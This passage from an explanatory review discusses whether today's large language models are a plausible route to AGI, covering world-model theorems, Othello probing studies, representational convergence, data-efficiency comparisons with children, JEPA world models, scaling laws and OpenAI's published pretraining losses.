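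Some of the assumptions are unnecessary. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For the random agents, the failure rate must be below one half and the estimates are less precise. The extended theorem still assumes a finite world with fixed rules in which every state remains reachable. Breaking a glass violates the last condition because the glass can't be restored, and a competitor who changes tactics violates the assumption of fixed rules. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need at least as much knowledge in realistic environments, which is plausible but unproved. An agent can also satisfy their bound without knowing about rare events. An error of 0.02 hardly matters for an outcome with probability 0.7, but an agent with the same error could completely miss an outcome with probability 0.01.

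The most important gap is that the theorem doesn't explain how an agent could acquire the knowledge it needs. It describes a finished agent in one environment, but an AGI would also have to cope with environments it had never encountered. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the old one, because the agent must also know what causes what.

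### A board nobody described

The theorem concerns agents that act, but there is also evidence that networks trained only to predict can pick up structure that nobody gave them. The best-known case involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so which moves are legal depends on all the earlier moves. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer with 25 million weights on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network received only the names of squares, not the board or the rules.

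To look for a board inside it, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the probes got 1.7% of the squares wrong on the trained network and 26.2% on a network with random weights. But these probes were small neural networks, so they might have worked out the board themselves. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a much simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums, has an error rate below 10% if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network had apparently organised the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

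The strongest evidence came from changing the network's activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the researchers edited the network's internal board, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. So the network was using its internal board to choose moves.

Later work has mostly confirmed this. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of various designs on the game. When trained on all the random games, each made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, and the models' internal features matched one another closely. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to about 3% to 6%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of the board a probe could get right from a simple record of who had played where, ignoring flips. Against that stricter baseline, the evidence for an internal board is strongest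 when squares are labeled "mine" and "yours".

However, the training data make a large difference. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier tests of a network trained on championship games instead of random ones. The network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Expert players reach only a narrow range of positions, and within that range a network can probably do well by using statistical shortcuts. Even networks trained on random games have some bias of this kind, as the wrong boards in the experiments by Vafa and colleagues showed.

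*MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "world model": a representation of the current state, and a model that predicts how actions will change it. The Othello probes and edits are mainly evidence of a state representation, which is less than the predictive model the theorem is about.

### Whether networks converge

If a task like Othello pushes different networks towards the same internal representation of the board, real-world tasks might push all capable networks towards the same representation of reality. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this is happening. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of one world, and a network that predicts either well enough would have to represent that world.

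They measured how similar two models are by comparing neighbours. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar lists. Then they found the ten other captions whose lists were most similar to that of the picture's own caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. If three did, the score was 0.3. The overall score is the average over all picture-caption pairs, and two unrelated models would get about 0.01.

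Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks represented images more similarly than those that did badly. More surprisingly, the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations and those of vision models placed the same items near each other, although it hadn't been trained on pictures. They suggest three reasons for this convergence: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. But the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16 out of 1, and they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

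Three re-tests in 2026 give a more limited picture. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Longer lists of numbers produce more chance similarity on some measures, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers measured how similar the models seemed after the captions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models weakened sharply, falling from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. This suggests that models increasingly place the same things close together, but there is little evidence that the distances between those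 things match.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even shared neighbours are a crude measure. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other cars near it, so two models can agree for lack of alternatives. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the collection was increased to 15 million, the score for one vision–language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same type kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision and language models thus seem to learn the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. The paper also reports that recent language models no longer became more like vision models as they improved on reasoning tests.

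Poor captions may explain part of that last result. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the test with detailed captions written by people, and the trend returned for newer models. Alignment had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a test of general knowledge, and 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. It had no significant correlation with skill at school mathematics. The best alignment scores between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same type. But they too used 1,024 pairs at a time, so the objection about fine detail still applies.

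Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reconcile these findings by treating the claims as stronger and weaker forms of agreement. The original hypothesis is the strongest form, and shared neighbours are evidence for one of the weakest. Other evidence suggests the overlap affects what models do. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers took the internal direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a given word, rotated it, and added it to an image model's internal representation of one region of a picture. The image model's output then named a different object in that region.

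The agreement among these models is less impressive because they have a good deal in common. All are neural networks trained on overlapping material from the internet, and people built them with similar aims and hardware. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' habits could account for some of the convergence. The convergence would mean more if a system with a very different origin had arrived at the same representations.

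### Comparing language models with brains

Researchers have found similarities between language models and human brain activity. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) took models trained to fill in missing parts of text and compared them with similar models trained on protein sequences. The weakest text model scored 0.23 for similarity to brain activity, and none of the protein models scored above 0.03. So the similarity depends on training on language, not simply on the models' design or training objective.

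It is harder to tell whether a model shares anything with the brain beyond the sentences both are processing. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) used recordings of brain activity for 627 sentences. Even a perfect model would not match such noisy recordings exactly, so the paper estimated a noise ceiling by comparing one set of brain-derived data with another. Only 5% to 13% of that ceiling was specific to the brain.

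The same researchers trained language models to match the brain data as well as to predict text, and trained control models to match shuffled or random data. Matching the brain data changed the models' internal organisation, but matching the control data largely did too. The models trained on brain data did not do reliably better than the controls on a test of grammar, although one set of 627 sentences is too small to rule out a benefit from brain data. By contrast, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models lost some linguistic competence when researchers removed their similarity to brain activity, but that procedure could have removed information about language in general. For now, comparisons with the brain give only weak support to the idea that general intelligence converges on one set of representations whatever its origin.

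### What convergence would say about AGI

Suppose convergence is nevertheless real and holds for every capable system, whatever its design. Then a representation found in today's LLMs would probably turn up in AGI too, and researchers could learn a good deal about what AGI will represent by studying LLMs. But the same assumption would make LLMs poor evidence of how AGI will learn, because systems that learn in different ways would end up with the same representations.

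There are already signs that different training methods can need networks of very different sizes to reach similar representations. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting compact descriptions, the approach LeCun favours. It proves that, under certain conditions, such networks will learn the same representation from pictures as from text, up to a rotation. In its experiments, a text network of this kind with 109 million weights agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did, which had been trained to predict the next token.

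A system might also have an excellent representation but be unable to acquire another. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both can answer every question about the map, including new ones. Then each receives reports about a new set of connections between the places. One draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference.

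Wu argues that neither a good internal map nor skill in using it settles the matter, but does not claim that LLMs are like the system that keeps its old map. The argument splits premise 2 into a claim about representations and a claim about learning. There is fair evidence that present systems share some of the representations that general intelligence would need, at least in broad outline, but this evidence hardly bears on whether they share its way of learning. It also matters whether we count the training process or the finished network as the learner. In the Othello experiments, gradient descent found the board through training on 20 million games, after which the weights stayed fixed. The finished network's skill at predicting legal moves in Othello doesn't show whether it could work out the board of another game.

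## The argument that AGI needs learning algorithms we have not found

Some researchers think that AGI will depend on learning algorithms nobody has discovered. If they are right, premise 3 is false, because enlarging today's systems would not supply those algorithms. The two most detailed versions of this argument start from nearly opposite ideas about what intelligence is made of.

### Many missing ideas

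Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski, argues roughly as follows:

1. A very capable mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas.
2. Evolution found them through a very rich search.
3. People have found few such ideas, and not very impressive ones.
4. The performance of present systems is only weak evidence that they contain the rest.

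Benson-Tilsen mainly argues that nobody should be confident that AGI is a few years away. His argument also implies that AGI will probably contain important algorithms that today's LLMs lack.

Benson-Tilsen says that silicon does not implement these ideas by default, just as piles of steel don't happen to be bridges. One reply is that nobody has to put the ideas in by hand, because training finds algorithms by itself, as it found a representation of the Othello board. A big enough network could hold almost any algorithm, but Benson-Tilsen answers that training still has to find it. Another reply is that the algorithms are implicit in the training data, so a network that predicts human writing well enough must learn to think as the writers did. He answers that writers leave out most of their thinking. Mathematicians, for example, publish the finished proof but not the false starts or the many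 small judgments about which ideas to abandon.

That is a good objection to pretraining, but a weaker one to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model produces its own false starts and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This trains the process of discovery, at least in subjects where a program can check the result.

Benson-Tilsen thinks evolution's search was rich because it varied many features of the brain at once and tested how well each design let a mind develop over years of seeing, moving and playing. The human genome, which stores the results of this search, has about three billion base pairs, or some 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of them concern the brain. That is far too little to specify the brain's roughly 150 trillion connections one by one, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. It is still enough to hold a great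 many algorithmic ideas, since the program that trains an LLM is much smaller.

Some features that evolved in the brain may also solve problems that computers don't have. Brain cells are slow and noisy, and each has access only to local signals, whereas gradient descent on a computer can calculate how every weight in the network affected the error. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern, points out that researchers have proposed many learning rules that brain cells could plausibly follow, but that these have at best matched gradient descent.

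The claim that people have found few ideas is harder to assess. Since 2017 researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. They perform roughly as well as transformers. Some defenders of scaling infer that architecture matters little and that most gains come from size. But all these networks learn by gradient descent, usually on the same task of predicting text, so how they are trained could equally be what limits them. Their similar results count mainly against the idea that a better architecture alone would be enough.

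In support of his last premise, Benson-Tilsen says that people concluded LLMs were surprisingly intelligent, when they should also have concluded that the tasks LLMs performed needed less general intelligence than everyone had supposed. He says LLMs perform poorly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people do, and fail at things that would be easy for a person who knew as much. Demski largely agreed about these weaknesses in 2025. When he asked LLMs to prove new theorems, they usually assumed what they were meant to prove.

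The first of these weaknesses is much less evident now that LLMs have settled famous open problems, although Benson-Tilsen could still ask whether they formed the key concepts themselves. The need for data has changed less and is easier to measure.

### One missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects AGI to depend on a single, fairly simple learning algorithm that LLMs don't have. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer sheet of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks nearly all of it runs the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, although nothing in their evolution had trained them for rocketry. Byrnes concludes that there is a learning algorithm that enables people to invent new sciences. He thinks LLMs will never manage anything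 comparable without human help, because their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text. He also expects the missing algorithm to be efficient enough to train an AGI on a single gaming graphics card.

One of Byrnes's examples is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without exposure to any grammatical language. An LLM trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar. The children's case shows that humans don't learn only by imitation, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to neural networks in general. In a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, networks that started from random weights and had to cooperate in a simulated world developed signals with consistent meanings. They learned by pursuing shared goals, as the children presumably did, rather than by predicting text. Inventing science also took many generations of people who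 taught one another. Few people would invent much if they grew up alone, so the ability Byrnes attributes to the cortex comes partly from culture.

Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea of a single learning algorithm to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. Others think the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular purposes. If they are right, Byrnes's argument loses its main premise, but Benson-Tilsen's becomes stronger, because there would be more ideas left to find.

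Even if the cortex is uniform, its algorithm may not be very different from the ones already in use. Some of Byrnes's critics think that the cortex, like a transformer, builds a large predictive model of the world. Byrnes himself says that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortical layers do. Until that is settled, nobody can be sure that the algorithm is new. Byrnes replies that cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers, and that a correct theory would already have let someone build a machine with human abilities.

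The lack of physical resemblance between artificial and biological neurons is weak evidence either way. The historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), calls the 1940s model of the neuron behind today's networks "complete rubbish". But a component can be far more complicated than the job it does. Byrnes himself has pointed out that engineers need 22 parameters to describe the physics of a transistor, although in a computer it only switches on and off.

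Another reply is that the important gap lies outside the cortex. Deeper regions such as the basal ganglia help to select actions and process rewards, and an LLM may have no good equivalent of them. In that case, AGI could be something like an LLM with more parts added. Byrnes grants that the cortex works with these regions, so the disagreement is partly about where the difficulty lies. Human abilities prove that some physical system can learn as people do, but they don't show how different that system is from existing networks.

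### How much language a child needs

If LLMs lack an important learning algorithm, we would expect them to learn less than people do from the same amount of experience. Children hear an estimated two to seven million words a year, according to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by the age of twelve. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 LLM, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is more than 100,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard, and some later models were trained on more than twice as many tokens as Llama 3.1.

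Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much of this text is necessary. In its main tracks, competitors train a language model from scratch on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and both limits remain in the 2026 round. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains the upper limit by noting that children can acquire language from fewer words.

The usual test of grammar in language models, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the leading results. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words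 and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and the pooled judgments of 20 people score 96%.

Demski says BabyLM did the most to persuade him that the need for data is not a basic flaw of neural networks. With some design changes and repeated passes through the text, a transformer can reach the level of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on about as many words as a child hears. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far below a child in most other respects.

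Results on harder grammar also give the sceptics some support. To turn "the boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. Children learn to do this even though they hear few examples that would rule out the simpler rule of moving the first verb. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2-type network scored 65% on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words. On the part of the test about forming questions, it did hardly better than chance, and training on 50 million words did not help.

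They also note that replacing child-directed speech with encyclopedia text made no consistent difference to the models, and infer that children and LLMs learn by different computations. This second piece of evidence is weaker, because linguists disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them, and in some societies children hear very little of it.

The winning entries' training was less like a child's learning than the word limits suggest. Some went through their text ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words processed a billion. The model with the best BLiMP scores took a third of its training text from a collection written by another LLM, so it may have benefited indirectly from that LLM's much larger training set. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the computation an entry used and its performance.

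Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but not yet through mechanisms that people could plausibly use. The results make it hard to maintain that gradient descent needs trillions of words to learn basic grammar. They are much weaker evidence about how much text models need for reasoning and knowledge of the world, which are the main reasons companies use so much.

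### A different mechanism or a different start

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that comparisons between people and networks usually ignore how much earlier learning a person brings to any new task. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders or enemies by sight. People finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than twenty for the disguised version. They explored it almost at random, and many said they had fallen back on rote memorization. Removing most of these visual cues hardly affected a program that had never relied on them. Much of the players' original speed therefore came from what they already knew about ladders and enemies.

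An LLM can also learn quickly once it has prior knowledge to build on. After pretraining, it can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this explanation well, since it usually needed fewer actions than people to work out new environments. The results suggest that a trained network can learn some short tasks as efficiently as an adult, even though its training was far less efficient than human learning.

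Driving is a harder case. A teenager learns it in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles. But the teenager also has some 17 years of experience with moving objects, and a brain far larger than any network that fits in a car's computer. In a comment on the same post, Byrnes accepts that this comparison is unfair and proposes a better one, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. He says that no existing program could then drive, and that if one could, somebody would already have used it, because Waymo's approach takes so much more work. The post's author concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about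 two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried either experiment.

Children also start with senses, which a model trained only on text lacks, and by two estimates they take in more data through sight alone than such a model gets from text. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain more than 50 times as much data as an LLM's training text contains. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* uses a lower, measured rate for the optic nerve and a larger amount of text, and calculates that a twelve-year-old has received about 15 times as much visual information as a leading model's training text contains.

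But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and Byrnes and Gwern both object that people born blind are not noticeably less intelligent. So sight can't be the main reason people learn so much from so few words, though some experience of a world beyond text may still matter.

The size of the brain is another possible explanation, because larger networks learn more from each example. If one connection between brain cells counts as one parameter, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A standard formula for the prediction error of a language model gives some idea of how much this could help:

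error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces only the middle term. The published value of β is about 0.37, so training on 100,000 times less text makes the last term about 70 times larger. If the formula holds at this scale, size alone cannot explain how children learn from so little language. It may well not hold, because researchers fitted it to networks that were much smaller than a brain and trained in the ordinary way.

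Earlier learning explains a good deal of the gap in how much data adults and LLMs need, but much less of the gap for infants, who have only their genes and a little experience. Evolution had to find whatever the genes supply, whether that is a better learning rule or useful expectations about the world. LLMs may acquire some of the same expectations from text, though they need far more data to do so. The gap is therefore strong evidence that people and LLMs are trained differently, and weaker evidence that the algorithms they end up learning are different. It doesn't show that AGI must learn from as little data as a child does, because a company can supply far more text than a parent can.

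### Predicting descriptions and planning with them

LeCun proposes replacing next-token prediction with a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a JEPA, one network, the encoder, turns a scene into a fairly short list of numbers that describes it, and does the same for the scene that follows. A second network, the predictor, uses the first description, and in some versions an action, to predict the second. Training reduces the distance between the predicted description and the real one. Prediction would be trivially easy if the encoder gave every scene the same description, so the designers have to add something that keeps the descriptions informative.

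Such a system can plan by trying out actions in its predictor. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. It encodes a picture of the cup on the shelf as its goal, then predicts the description that each of many possible sequences of movements would produce. It makes the first movement of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, then looks again and repeats the process. An LLM can write out a plan and describe its likely consequences, but it has no separate model of the world in which a planner could test each step.

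The encoder could be a transformer, but the system would choose its actions differently from an LLM. Its learned algorithm might also differ, although the JEPA-trained text network described earlier learned representations quite similar to those of vision models.

World models have had modest results so far. *Transformer* reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before on command, but that planning with such models is still limited to fairly short and specific tasks. Other kinds of world model can generate realistic surroundings, but these tend to last only a few minutes and allow few actions. Oliver Cameron, the head of the world-model company Odyssey, compares current general-purpose world models to GPT-2. World models will also need far more data to improve, and some start-ups now pay people to film themselves doing housework. This need for data makes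 it less likely that changing the training objective will by itself produce a learner that needs as little data as a child does.

The best evidence for planning inside a learned model comes from related programs that play games. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, trained on about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where a human player scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 of the games, but in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, it scored 100 points, while a person scores about 70,000. Byrnes objects that the two-hour figure is misleading because such programs also learn from a great deal of imagined play. Still, these programs show that existing methods can learn quickly from limited real experience in a small world with frequent rewards. No program built this way has come close to today's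 LLMs in range of abilities.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence suggests that most researchers shared the sceptics' conclusion in early 2025. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (2025) reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up LLMs was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The article defines AGI as systems that learn at least as effectively as people.

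That is a judgment about scaling alone. Someone who expected AGI to be an LLM with one new kind of training could have given the same answer as someone who expected a completely different system, so "dead end" is stronger than the figure supports. Some of the respondents' reasons also look weaker now. They mentioned that test scores were stagnating and that GPT-5 had not appeared, but OpenAI released GPT-5 later that year, and the models of 2026 are far more capable.

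Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, gave a reason that depends less on recent progress. He told Live Science that current methods train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a fixed series of steps. Such a circuit may have to be enormous to represent even a simple concept, and it then resembles a lookup table with gaps. For example, a circuit without loops can't represent a general rule for adding numbers of any length, so it has to handle each length separately.

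This applies to a single pass through a transformer. An LLM that writes out its reasoning runs the circuit again for every token and can use what it has already written, which gives it a kind of loop. Russell's evidence for the gaps is that ordinary players can beat Go programs that are otherwise far stronger than any human, by steering the game into unusual positions that the programs misjudge. The programs had therefore learned to win at Go without fully learning some of its basic concepts.

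## The argument that present systems are a plausible starting point

People might build AGI with existing methods, without first finding the algorithms that Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes think are missing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this possibility in 2016, the year before the transformer appeared, and called it prosaic AGI. Such a system could replicate human behaviour without its makers having discovered anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, though they would still have had to settle many details of design and training.

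Christiano put the chance that AGI will be prosaic at more than 10%. His main evidence was that over about thirty years, learning algorithms with a lot of computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think. He wanted safety researchers to start with prosaic AGI because they could work on it immediately, whereas they could not study an algorithm that had yet to be found. A probability of 10% is enough to justify that choice, but it is far too low to support a prediction that AGI will be prosaic. Benson-Tilsen, who mainly argues against confidence, could accept that figure and still hold that ideas are missing.

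The term "prosaic AGI" also covers systems other than larger LLMs. Christiano expected people to train a superhuman prosaic system by reinforcement learning, because he thought other known methods would need new ideas to get past human performance. But LLMs got most of their knowledge from predicting text, and reinforcement learning came later. So someone in 2016 could have correctly predicted that known methods would achieve a lot, but misjudged which of them would matter most.

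### What a scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in existing methods comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's prediction error to its size and its training data. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted such a formula to their errors. It helped them choose the size of a new model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula has the same form as the one used earlier to compare LLMs with children. With the constants that a re-analysis corrected in 2024, it is

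loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the pretraining penalty described earlier, averaged over all tokens. For Chinchilla, the three terms are 1.82, 0.081 and 0.075, which add up to a loss of 1.98. At that loss, the model typically gives the true next token a probability of about 14%.

A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need about a hundred times as much computation. The last two terms of its loss would be 0.036 and 0.032, giving a loss of 1.89 and a typical probability of 15%. Another hundredfold increase in computation would lower the loss only to 1.85. The loss could never fall below 1.82, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

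This is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a larger model. But the formula takes in only the number of weights (N) and tokens (D), not what the network computes. Two networks could reach a loss of 1.98 by different algorithms, just as two networks drew the same skull. Curves of the same general shape also fit networks without attention, such as Mamba. The formula also doesn't predict which tasks a model will master as its loss falls from 1.98 to 1.89. So a scaling law is evidence that larger networks will predict better, which is a weaker claim than either one in premise 3.

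### What OpenAI's loss record adds

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. With the article, he published the prediction losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, from 2022. OpenAI measured them on part of its own code that it had kept out of the training data, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

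*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the true next token. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but he is struck by how closely it still follows the models' apparent ability.

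Most of the fall in pretraining loss is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under a scaling law with fixed constants, we would expect the fall to slow, because each further increase in size and data brings a smaller gain.

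The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research improvements and unused computing power took effect almost at once. Some of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the earlier comparisons. A backlog of this kind would not require a new kind of learner, but the losses can't rule one out, because OpenAI has not published everything it changed.

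Pachocki's view is harder to reconcile with the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the loss barely changed but the models became far more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to models that reason at length. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not capture at all, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki.

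Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning only brought out abilities that pretraining had already supplied. Raschka holds a similar view, that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Even so, anyone who had extrapolated from pretraining alone in 2023 would have failed to predict most of the progress of the next three years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

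### Training stages and their ceilings

The history of added stages can support the view that today's systems are a good starting point, as Abram Demski argued in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He had first made a simpler argument, that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just at the human level. GPT-1, he said, wrote roughly like a child in elementary school, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model of 2024, like a graduate student. Benson-Tilsen replied that stopping at the human level would be no coincidence, because people wrote nearly all the training data. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

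His better argument is that each stage of training has a limit, and that companies have twice added a stage with a higher limit. With pretraining alone, a model can at best learn to do whatever people can produce a lot of data for. That already includes more than any one person could write, because the data include measurements and computer output.

Around 2022 OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. The model is now limited by people's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one. This limit is often higher than their ability to write a good answer, because many people who could not write a good novel can recognise one. In practice a model falls short of this limit, since the second network learns human judgment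 imperfectly and the people giving feedback often work in a hurry.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which produced the reasoning models of 2024, a program judges the model's answers. The model can then find solutions that no person would have written or even thought promising. The proofs of 2026 leave little doubt that this training can take models beyond what people had achieved in mathematics.

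Demski also imagined where later limits might be. A model that could combine everything people know, step by step, might reach the deductive closure of human knowledge, his term for all the conclusions that follow from it. If the model could also infer general rules from scattered examples, it would go further. He cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained LLMs on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write out the function's code, which was not in the training data.

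Raising the ceiling, though, does not guarantee that a network will reach it. Two added stages are also little evidence from which to predict a third. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies extending the pattern to truly creative work, and the present stages do not obviously justify it. Although a program can check a formal proof in minutes, none can check whether a new concept in biology will still seem useful in ten years. Training models on such slow and uncertain judgments might take only an ordinary extension of reinforcement learning, or it might require one of the ideas that Benson-Tilsen thinks are missing.

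Someone in the audience compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Whenever a critic names a weakness of LLMs, Demski can suggest a repair, but there will always be another weakness that nobody has thought of. Safety researchers often say the same about plans to make AI safe. Demski replied that safety researchers may not get another chance if they miss one problem in a superintelligent system, whereas capability researchers can try again if they train a model that cannot do something. Capability researchers therefore don't need a complete theory of intelligence before they start.

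This is a good reason to think that trial and error could eventually lead to AGI, although large training runs take months and cost too much for any company to retry indefinitely. It is a weaker reason to think that AGI will resemble today's models. Developers might fix failures by adding a memory that changes during use, or a separate model of the world for planning. After enough such fixes, the result might have little in common with GPT-6 Astra except being a large trained network. LeCun and Silver can also try again after a failure, so Demski's point supports their projects as much as OpenAI's.

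### How much the networks have changed since 2017

Some companies publish the design and weights of their models, so outsiders can see how much the transformer has changed in eight or nine years. The original was a translation program with at most 213 million parameters. One half read a sentence and the other half wrote the translation. Most LLMs keep only the writing half. Designers have also changed how the network keeps track of word order and how it stops its internal numbers from growing or shrinking too much between layers.

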